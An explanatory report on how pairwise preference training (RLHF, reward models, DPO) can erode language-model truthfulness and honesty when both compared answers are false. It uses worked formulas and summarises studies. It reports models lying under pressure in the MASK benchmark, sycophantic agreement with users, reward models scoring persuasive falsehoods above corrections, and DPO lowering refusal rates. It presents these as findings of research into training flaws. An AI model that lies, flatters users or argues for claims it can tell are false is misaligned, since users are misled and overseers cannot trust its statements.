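# Effects of forced binary preference feedback on the truthfulness and honesty of language models

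## How pairwise feedback trains a model, and what truthfulness and honesty mean

Developers commonly train chatbots on human preferences. People read two answers a language model gave to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developers then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. The best-known methods of this type are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They are appealing partly because people can often judge answers they could not have written themselves.

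Some pairs, however, contain no good answer. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked several sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 why you shouldn't sit close to the television. The largest version answered that doing so "can damage your eyes", and a smaller one answered, "Television sets are very dangerous." The researchers marked both answers false. If a rater had to choose between these two answers, either choice would add a false answer to the training data as the better one.

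It is not obvious that training on clicks like hers makes a model less truthful or less honest. A model that has only imitated text from the web repeats the misconceptions in that text, and Lin and colleagues listed RLHF among the possible remedies. It also matters why the rater clicked. If she knew that both answers were false and had no way to record it, the forced format is to blame. If she believes that television damages the eyes, the problem is her judgement, and a button for "both false" would have changed nothing. She may also have had doubts but no time or means to look the matter up. The click looks the same in the data in all three cases, so an experiment that finds harm does not by itself show which of them caused it.

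### Demonstrations and comparisons

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, in the usual order of steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them through training that raised the probability it gave to the contractors' words. This stage used about 13,000 prompts and no comparisons. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) instead fine-tuned their models on the preferred answers from an existing set of comparisons, so the raters' choices shaped the models from the start.

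The next step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a simpler method in which a crowdworker chatted with the model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked one to continue the conversation.

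The two projects gave raters different instructions about truth. Anthropic's researchers told crowdworkers to choose the "more helpful and honest" reply and said explicitly that lying isn't helpful. But Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled the training data, and Ouyang and colleagues reversed that order only for the final evaluations. Both datasets therefore record which answer a person liked better after a fairly quick reading, with truth as one consideration among several, rather than which answer was truer.

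### From clicks to scores

A click on one pair gives no direct guidance about a new answer to a new prompt. The developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To connect such numbers with clicks they need an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

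Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are their scores. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is 3 higher, the probability is about 0.95.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed clicks as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the loss for one comparison as −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where A is now the answer that the rater clicked. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the clicked answer scores 3 higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 lower. Training on a comparison therefore raises the clicked answer's score relative to the other's, most strongly when the reward model had scored the other answer higher.

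The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the predicted choice, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. The formula also has no term for whether an answer is true. It treats a pair of false answers the same way as a pair with one true answer, which is the starting point for the worry about forced choices.

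### From scores to a new model

InstructGPT's last stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. What PPO tries to maximise is the average, over prompts and answers, of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

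In this formula, x is a prompt and y is the model's answer to it. r(x, y) is the reward model's score, with the prompt now written out. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the starting model, usually the model after SFT. The positive number β sets how strongly the formula penalizes moving away from the starting model. If the model in training gives an answer ten times its original probability, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the deduction is 2.3β. Averaged over the answers of the model in training, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

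The deduction is there because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those that people compared. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without it, the model could drift toward answers whose scores mean little, or collapse into giving the same high-scoring answer repeatedly. Ouyang and colleagues added one more term in their main models, γ times the average log-probability of ordinary pretraining text, because performance on some standard language tests had dropped. The number γ sets the weight of that term, which disappears when γ is zero.

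The best possible solution to the penalised problem has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ). If A scores one point higher than B, the odds are multiplied by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The same small preference can therefore barely change a model or reverse which answer it favors, depending on β, which raters never see. The starting model also matters, because an answer it almost never gave stays rare unless its score is high enough to compensate.

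Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Their derivation turns the solution around and solves it for the score:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the awkward part, since computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, and both answers belong to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss in which the model's own probabilities take the place of the scores:

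DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) )

Again, A is the clicked answer and B the other, and training minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons. The other symbols mean the same as they did for PPO. Each step raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, and the change is larger the more the current model has the two in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as still present implicitly, through π₀, although there is no separate penalty for drift.

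DPO directly changes the probabilities of the rater's two television answers. Under PPO, her choice affects the model only through what the reward model has generalised from it, which might be something about television, giving a specific reason, or length.

### Three uses of the word "binary"

"Binary" feedback can mean three things. The rater may choose between two answers. The label may not record the strength of a preference, so that a narrow preference and an overwhelming one count the same. Or a single answer may be graded right or wrong, as when a program checks a sum or a user gives a reply a thumbs-down. This report is about the first two. Right/wrong grading differs from them because it can mark both of the television answers as wrong.

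An interface that asks raters to choose between two answers can also record how strongly they prefer one. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with no neutral point. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons at the weakest strength and treated the rest as binary and equally weighted. Their data therefore contain no ties, though a worker who found two replies about equally good could in effect drop the pair by choosing the weakest setting. A pair of false replies could still stay in the data, because a worker who thought both were false but one was much better written could honestly report a strong preference. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert says that almost everyone now trains on pairs in this reduced form, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected",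 whatever scale the raters used. Some interfaces do let raters choose a tie.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Truthfulness depends on whether a model's statements match the world, while honesty depends on whether they match what the model internally treats as true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if it states only what is true, though in practice it allows for occasional errors, and as honest if it states only what it believes. It also calls a system "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, so a model that states a falsehood either has a false belief or has said something it does not believe.

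A model that tells a user that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis, and gives the same answer when asked neutrally, is honest but wrong. A different model correctly puts the 2020 US poverty rate at 11.4% when asked neutrally, but writes in a press release for a politician that the rate was below 5%. This model is dishonest even though its belief is correct, because its statement contradicts that belief.

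Preference training could make a model less truthful by changing what it treats as true or by changing just what it is willing to assert. Only the second change would also make it less honest. Evans and colleagues warn that enforcing honesty alone can create a related problem, because a system that is rewarded for a falsehood and punished for dishonesty has an incentive to believe the falsehood.

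Whether language models have beliefs is open to dispute, and anyone who assumes they do still needs a way to measure them. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to infer beliefs from what they called a big black box, so they measured only truthfulness. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief by its behaviour, as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. They ask a neutral question three times, add two indirect questions if the claim is yes-or-no, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to misstate the same fact. They count the reply as a lie if it asserts something that contradicts the model's belief, but not if it is evasive.

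Among 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest on this measure (−0.60). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, lied on 44.5% of the examples. People wrote the prompts to elicit lies, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such models lie in ordinary use. The scoring is also imperfect. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their automatic pipeline agreed with them 86.4% of the time. Still, the opposite correlations are evidence against the idea that knowing more makes a model more honest.

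A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated model still says false things, but readers can use its confidence to judge how much to trust each answer. For reward models, calibration instead means that the difference between two answers' scores accurately predicts how often raters prefer the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model for helpfulness was very well calibrated in this sense. A reward model can be perfectly calibrated in this way and still carry no information about which answer is true.

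A model can also abstain by giving an answer that asserts nothing, such as "I don't know". A model that always abstained would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless, so a truthfulness score needs to be paired with some measure of informativeness. A model that replies "I don't know" to a question it could have answered is hardly being candid, but Lin and colleagues count the reply as true because nobody can yet determine systematically what a model knows.

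Their test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. They selected 437 of them by discarding candidates that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. An answer passes if it asserts nothing literally false, and it is rated separately for whether it is informative. A multiple-choice version compares the probabilities that a model assigns to ready-made true and false answers. The questions cover well-known misconceptions rather than facts in general. Because the test compares answers with facts and not with the model's beliefs, a high score is evidence of truthfulness, but Ren and colleagues complain that developers often present such results as evidence of honesty.

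## What a label teaches when both answers are false

A label that only compares two answers cannot record that both are bad. Suppose the rater with the two television answers clicks "can damage your eyes". Even if she knows that both answers are false, the training data records only that this one should score higher than the other. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so scores of 5 and 4 fit her click exactly as well as scores of −5 and −6. If "I don't know" scores 0 on the same question, the first pair of scores puts both falsehoods above the abstention and the second puts both below it. Clicking the other answer would not settle which is right. Neither would a stronger preference, which only widens the gap between the scores, or a tie, which shows only that they are equal.

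A reward model can learn how two false answers compare with a better one if raters also compare one of them with "I don't know" or with a true answer to the same question. If the prompt has only the one pair, how high the model scores the two answers overall depends on what it learned from other prompts.

That level can carry information about absolute quality, although the Bradley-Terry loss does not require it to. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested reward models on a task where the level matters, picking the best 30% of answers from a pool that covers many prompts. From each score, it subtracted the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt, which leaves every ranking within a prompt intact. The selection got worse for all six main models. For the three that had learned from comparisons, the drop was between 0.15 and 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale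 from 0 to 4. Training on absolute ratings helped further. A small reward model that learned each prompt's average rating selected answers with a mean rating 0.18 points higher than a Bradley-Terry model did.

But getting the overall level of a prompt's scores right would not by itself protect truthfulness. In the formula for the best possible solution, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt multiplies both exp( r(x, y) / β ) and Z(x) by the same factor, so the constant cancels. The model has to give some answer, and marking all of them down equally doesn't change how likely it is to give each one. Truthfulness depends on how far the two falsehoods score below better answers to the same question, and the click contains no information about that gap.

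### Why the update goes to confidence

Training a reward model means finding features of the answers that predict the clicks. Lambert lists honesty, tone, format and length among the things that a reward model compresses into one number. Two features are enough for an illustration:

r = w_t · t + w_c · c

Here t is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, c is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one, and w_t and w_c are weights that training adjusts. Treating a Bradley-Terry score as a weighted sum of features dates back to work by Springall in 1973, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024).

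When a rater clicks A rather than B, one training step changes the weights in proportion to these quantities:

change in w_t: ( 1 − σ(r(A) − r(B)) ) · (t_A − t_B)

change in w_c: ( 1 − σ(r(A) − r(B)) ) · (c_A − c_B)

The first factor, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also gives, shrinks as the reward model assigns a higher probability to the rater's choice. The second factor matters more here because t_A and t_B are both 0 in a false-false pair, so w_t does not change, regardless of who the rater is or why they chose an answer. If one answer is confident and the other hedged, the whole update goes to w_c.

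In this example, which uses invented numbers, raters pick the confident answer in 80% of the false-false pairs that differ in confidence. The weight that reproduces this rate is w_c = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386. In pairs with one true and one false answer, both equally confident, raters pick the true one 70% of the time, which gives w_t = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847. The middle column below shows the resulting scores. The last column shows the scores if raters instead pick the true answer 90% of the time, which raises w_t to 2.197.

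| Answer | Score if truth wins 70% | Score if truth wins 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Confident truth | 2.23 | 3.58 |
| Confident falsehood | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Hedged truth | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Hedged falsehood | 0 | 0 |

In the 70% case, the confident falsehood scores 0.539 higher than the hedged truth, so the reward model predicts that raters would choose the falsehood 63% of the time, though no rater saw that comparison. In the 90% case, it predicts they would choose the falsehood 31% of the time. The two answers score equally when raters pick the true answer in pairs that have one as often as they pick the confident answer in pairs where both are false. Careful judgement on the first kind of pair can therefore outweigh the preference for confidence learned from the second.

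Optimization then amplifies the preference for whichever answer scores higher. With β = 0.1, the best possible solution multiplies the odds of the confident falsehood against the hedged truth by about 220 in the 70% case, and the odds of the hedged truth against the confident falsehood by about 3,300 in the 90% case. A confident truth scores highest in both cases, so training favors stating a known answer plainly, and the harm occurs on questions where the model would otherwise have hedged.

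If the 70% comes from pairs of hedged answers, the 63% follows without assuming additivity. The confident falsehood beats the hedged falsehood by 1.386, and the hedged truth beats the hedged falsehood by 0.847, so the confident falsehood beats the hedged truth by 0.539, which corresponds to 63%. Additivity still looks like the model's weak point, since a real reward model could learn that confidence improves a true answer and worsens a false one. However, it would have to learn the effect on false answers from false-false pairs, and in the example raters reward confidence in those pairs.

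The subtraction needs a common scale, which people may not have. A rater who has little preference between two falsehoods and picks the more fluent one may still choose a hedged truth over either. Comparing the truth directly with each falsehood would reveal this, but it might not be enough to correct the scores. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which raters choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% of the time, and B over C 62% of the time. The best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A because B beats C more often than A does, even though raters slightly prefer A when they compare A and B directly.

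The example also optimistically assumes that the reward model can detect truth perfectly. A real reward model has to infer truth from the text and its own knowledge, and where it fails, w_t has no truth signal to weight. However, the 80% figure is made up, and the argument fails if real raters do not favor confident falsehoods. Some weight on confidence may also be useful where confident answers are more often right.

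### How often both answers are false

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability a, and developers sample two answers independently, both are false with probability (1 − a)², which is 49% at a = 0.3 and 1% at a = 0.9. Only pairs with exactly one true answer change w_t. These make up 2a(1 − a) of all pairs, or 42% at a = 0.3 and 18% at a = 0.9.

Average accuracy can hide a large number of false-false pairs. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. It is right half the time overall, but 41% of the pairs are false-false, compared with 25% if its accuracy were 0.5 on every prompt. The extra 16 points are the variance of accuracy across prompts. The share of pairs with exactly one true answer, the only pairs in which truth can decide which answer is preferred, drops from 50% to 18%.

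Refusals show similar clustering. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) sampled two answers per unsafe prompt from each of two chat models, which initially refused 80.5% and 74.4% of the time. If each model were equally likely to refuse every prompt, both answers would be refusals for about 65% and 55% of the prompts, respectively. In fact, both were refusals for over 70%.

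Collecting more than two answers makes it less likely that all of them are false. At a = 0.3, four independent answers are all false 24% of the time, and nine are all false only 4% of the time. Pairs of false answers are just as common within these rankings, but most of them appear alongside a true answer, which gives them the link that a lone pair lacks.

In the two-feature example, the share of false-false pairs has no effect as long as each weight can reproduce its own rate exactly. The share matters when one weight has to fit different kinds of pairs. True-true pairs also have equal values of t, so they too affect only w_c. Suppose raters choose the confident answer 50% of the time when both answers are true and 80% of the time when both are false. With equal numbers of the two kinds, w_c settles at 0.619, the value for 65%, and the chance that the confident falsehood beats the hedged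 truth falls from 63% to 44%. If two-thirds of these pairs are false-false, that chance is 50%.

DPO can produce the same kind of distortion. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a toy example with three answers worth 2, 1 and 0 points and a model with only one adjustable parameter, which is not enough to represent every ordering. The model's average score starts at 1 point. In one run, DPO ranked the best answer last and lowered the average to 0.895. When the data contained ten comparisons of each pair, DPO ranked the best answer first and raised the average to 1.17.

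### One update on four answers

Under DPO, a click acts directly on the answer probabilities. In a second example, a model can give only four answers to a question: a true answer (20% of the time), an abstention (10%), falsehood A (40%) and falsehood B (30%). The model computes each probability from a logit, a raw number z, by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all four answers.

The DPO loss for the two falsehoods depends on log π(A | x) − log π(B | x). The sum cancels from this difference and leaves z_A − z_B. A training step therefore raises one of these logits, lowers the other by the same amount, and leaves the logits of the true answer and the abstention where they were. Suppose each logit moves by 0.1:

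| Answer | Before | After a click on A | After a click on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 20% | 19.7% | 20.1% |
| Abstention | 10% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| Falsehood A | 40% | 43.6% | 36.4% |
| Falsehood B | 30% | 26.8% | 33.4% |

The true answer's probability changes only because the four probabilities must add up to 1. It falls if the rater picks the false answer the model already gave more often, and rises if she picks the other false answer.

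Over one step these effects are tiny and nearly symmetrical, but the symmetry does not last. If B keeps winning, the true answer's probability peaks at 20.15%, returns to 20% once the two falsehoods have swapped probabilities, and then declines. The swap happens when each falsehood's logit has moved by 0.288. By the time each has moved by 1, the true answer is at 15.8% if B won and 13.4% if A won. With β = 0.1, moves of that size have only reduced the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.60, so training still pushes the logits strongly in the same directions.

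The training step moves the two logits symmetrically, but the rater expressed no view on that. Her choice of A is equally consistent with leaving A's logit unchanged and lowering only B's. In the extreme, B's probability falls to zero and the true answer's rises to 20 / 70, or 29%. Because the scores have no fixed zero, her label doesn't specify where the probability should go.

### When both answers lose probability

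The chosen answer always gains probability when each answer has its own logit, but it often loses probability in real networks, where all answers share the same parameters. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's, and it falls as that ratio rises. If the chosen answer A fell from 40% to 10% and the rejected answer B from 30% to 5%, the loss would go down, and the total probability of all other answers would rise from 30% to 85%.

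Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement, in which the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls during training along with the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected answers also both become much less likely on test data. The decline tends to persist. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three.

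Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty for drift. They prove that the DPO loss also fits a different objective, one that penalizes drift only on the answers that appear in the data. At the optimum of that objective, both answers in a pair end up with at most 1/e (about 37%) of their original probability if some answer outside the pair scores at least as high. A pair of false answers can easily meet this condition because the true answer lies outside the pair. The proof covers only optimal solutions, which a particular training run may not reach.

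The effect on truthfulness depends largely on which answers gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They attribute this to the way the model represents words. It stores a vector for each word, and the training step pushes its internal state along the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected words. If the words are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the remaining direction can favor a word with the opposite meaning.

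For longer answers, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two texts. On one large preference dataset, preferred answers always lost more probability in groups of pairs with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other barely predicted this loss.

Their experiment with unsafe prompts is the closest parallel to false-false pairs. A refusal was always labeled as better than a compliant answer, and a separate reward model broke ties, most of which were between two refusals. DPO on these labels nevertheless lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% in one model and from 74.4% to 33.4% in the other. Breaking ties at random gave similar results.

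Training on two bad answers does not necessarily push a model toward good ones. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of compliant answers, the refusal rate fell there too. Labels on two answers of the same kind can therefore move a model in a direction that no rater chose. Razin and colleagues did not sort answers by truth, so the experiment does not show which way two false answers would move a model.

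In a related analysis, Ren and Sutherland found that as DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer, the lost probability collects on whichever answer the model already considered most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it as draining probability from every response except the one the model is most confident in. In the four-answer example, the most likely answer other than the rejected one is always the other falsehood. If the true answer had started at 50%, the same effect would have favored the truth. Squeezing should therefore do the most damage on questions where a misconception is already the model's leading answer. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about mathematics, where DPO has tended to lower performance and only a few of the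 possible responses are correct.

Developers can counter displacement by adding an SFT term to the loss, so that the model also imitates the chosen answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that with such a term, the implicit reward of the chosen answers stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while that of the rejected answers fell to −14.2. DPO derives this reward from an answer's probability relative to the starting model. Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals, though keeping only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates more. When both answers in a pair are false, however, the SFT term trains the model to imitate a false answer.

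### When one falsehood is less wrong than the other

A defender of forced choices can object that the two-feature example treats all falsehoods as equally false. In a case from *Varying Shades of Wrong*, the shortest path through a network has length 5, so an answer of 8 is closer than an answer of 11. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a model on such pairs. A rater who picks the 8 records which answer is closer, and a "both false" button would lose that information.

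Suppose instead that t can take any value from 0 to 1. If two false answers have t = 0.6 and t = 0.2, a click on the first raises w_t. A click on the second lowers it, because t_A − t_B is then −0.4. This can happen when a rater prefers a confident falsehood to a hedged one, which often claims less and so is often less wrong. A false-false pair can therefore penalise truth under the graded definition, whereas under the all-or-nothing definition it could only fail to reward it. The effect depends on whether raters respond to the difference in accuracy or to something else.

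Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give the strongest reason to take the defence seriously. They argue that preference training depends much more on the difference between two answers than on how good either one is. In one test they used a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised the average to 81.1, far beyond anything in the data. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed, to 6.1.

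By analogy, training on pairs of false answers could make a model more accurate than either answer, if the better one is reliably preferred. But in the same experiment, the model far overshot on the one feature that separated the answers. If that feature is confidence, nothing in the method prevents the model from overshooting again.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for a simple classifier that gives yes-or-no labels. Two teachers label each example, and a student learns to prefer the better teacher's label over the worse one's, even if both teachers are weaker than the student. The main condition for improvement is

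(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · s > 0

where α_c, α_r and α₀ measure how closely the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student match the correct classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. The term s measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. With many dimensions and unrelated errors, s is close to zero and the better teacher's advantage wins out. A widespread taste for confidence is not an unrelated error, however, and a student that already bluffs would share it.

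The theorem also has limited relevance to pairs of false answers, because with yes-or-no labels, two wrong labels are identical and cancel from the loss. All of the student's improvement comes from examples where exactly one teacher is right. The result therefore supports learning from unreliable raters, but not learning from two false answers.

More direct evidence comes from mathematics. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO to an 8-billion-parameter model using four sets of pairs built from the same 3,500 problems, one for each combination of correct and incorrect solutions as winner and loser. The model scored about 71.1% on mathematics tests before training. After training, it scored lowest with pairs of two incorrect solutions, at 71.9%, and highest with the usual arrangement of correct over incorrect, at 73.0%. So training on pairs with no correct answer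 did no visible harm here. But the model also improved when incorrect solutions were preferred to correct ones, so the gain from two incorrect solutions is weak evidence that the labels had identified the less wrong one. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the learning to the quality of the reasoning steps, which a short factual answer may not contain.

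## What raters and reward models choose when one answer is true

The outcome of the two-feature example depended on two invented rates: how often raters pick the true answer when only one is true, and how often they pick the more confident answer when both are false. Experiments with real raters give rough values for the first rate and some indirect evidence about the second. The results vary widely with the kind of falsehood and the instructions raters receive.

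### What predicts a rater's click

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 of the pairs that Anthropic's crowdworkers had judged for helpfulness. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive, more polite or closer to the user's own beliefs. The formula they then fitted is the two-feature example with more features and real clicks:

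P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are about equal. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly that feature predicts the click when all other features are equal. On pairs held out of the fit, the formula predicted 71.3% of the clicks, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

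Raters tended to prefer replies that were more truthful and replies that matched the user's beliefs. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of raters' clicks, although assertiveness was a better one in some versions of the analysis. Any single feature moved a reply's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. The two-feature example gave confidence a weight of 1.386. That weight applied only to pairs of false replies, which Sharma and colleagues did not analyse separately, but the gap is a reason to doubt that real raters favor confidence as heavily as the example assumed.

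GPT-4 also had to judge which reply was more truthful, which is harder than judging which is more polite. Its mistakes would weaken the measured link between truthfulness and users' choices, so the analysis probably understates how much truthfulness mattered. The advantage of agreeable replies is also ambiguous, because the users themselves chose between the replies, and a reply that agreed with a user's false belief would have looked true to that user.

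### Corrections against persuasive falsehoods

To test how raters judge answers to someone else's false belief, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis. In each prompt, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer explained why the claim was wrong, and the other argued that it was right. A language model wrote both, but for the false answer the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This selection probably made the false answers harder to resist than ordinary model errors.

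Five crowdworkers judged each pair, making 1,330 choices in all. The researchers asked them only which answer was better and told them not to check facts elsewhere. The workers still tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions, which the researchers identified by the probability that Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2 assigned to each claim. So people who cannot look anything up do not simply choose whatever sounds best, even when the falsehood was optimized to sound good. Some choices of the misconception at the hardest level may not be mistakes. That level includes the arguable claim that "learning foreign languages improves your critical thinking", and Sharma and colleagues concede that some of their misconceptions may be true.

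The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 usually scored the correction higher too, but on the hardest of the eight levels, the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time. When the correction was replaced with a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right," the falsehood scored higher than the best of three denials for 95% of the misconceptions. This is partly a reasonable preference for answers with some content, since a denial without a reason doesn't help the user much. But if a model can tell that a claim is false and can't explain why, it would get a higher score by arguing for the claim.

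In another test, a model instructed to agree with the user generated 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the reward model selected the best. Selection made the answers more truthful, but at the hardest level about 75% of the selected answers still failed to refute the misconception. A perfect selector, which takes a truthful answer whenever the pool contains one, would have reduced this to about 25%. The reward model therefore failed to select an available truthful answer for roughly half of the misconceptions at this level.

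The same reward model chose truthful answers more often when the researchers inserted an exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant agreed to give it. The model must therefore have had information about truth that it underused in its ordinary scores, so its knowledge was not the only limit on how often it chose truthful answers. In terms of the two-feature example, it could detect t at least some of the time but gave it too little weight.

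Raters who prefer agreement are one plausible source of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 openly available models saved at different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained on text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, while every model with later training did so to some degree. Because later training includes both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and comparisons, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons.

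### Reward models on questions with known answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on questions whose answers a program can check. Four language models answered each question 32 times, and each test pair combined a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. The study mostly excluded questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. A reward model succeeds on a pair if it scores the correct answer higher, so guessing would succeed half the time.

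The table gives the results for Athene-RM-70B, which had the highest average, beside those of a baseline that scores answers only by their length.

| Test | Athene-RM-70B | Length only |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 77% | 48% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 79% | 50% |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 59% | 48% |
| Coding (MBPP-Plus) | 68% | 31% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62% | 52% |
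| Average | 69% | 46% |

These scores date from October 2024, and newer reward models may well do better. They show how much other features could influence a reward model of that period. The average of 69% is close to the 70% at which a confident falsehood outscored a hedged truth in the two-feature example. Frick and colleagues did not match their pairs for confidence, so the agreement is partly luck. But on the science questions, where the rate was 59%, even a fairly mild preference for confident wording could have led a reward model to score a confident falsehood above a hedged truth.

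In most of the coding pairs, the correct program was in the shorter answer, so raters who like long answers would train a reward model to prefer the wrong one. Two of the trained reward models did worse than guessing on coding, at 49% and 44%. Larger models were not reliably better. One with 340 billion parameters averaged 61%, the same as one with 8 billion.

Frick and colleagues also prompted general chatbots to act as judges. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 68% of the time with one set of judging instructions and 59% with another. The model and the kind of task were the same, so the wording of the instructions can account for a good part of a judge's error rate.

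### Errors in assertive answers

A rater has to notice a falsehood before she can penalize it. In Sharma's experiment the falsehood was the main point of the answer, but in everyday use it may be one wrong detail in a recipe or summary.

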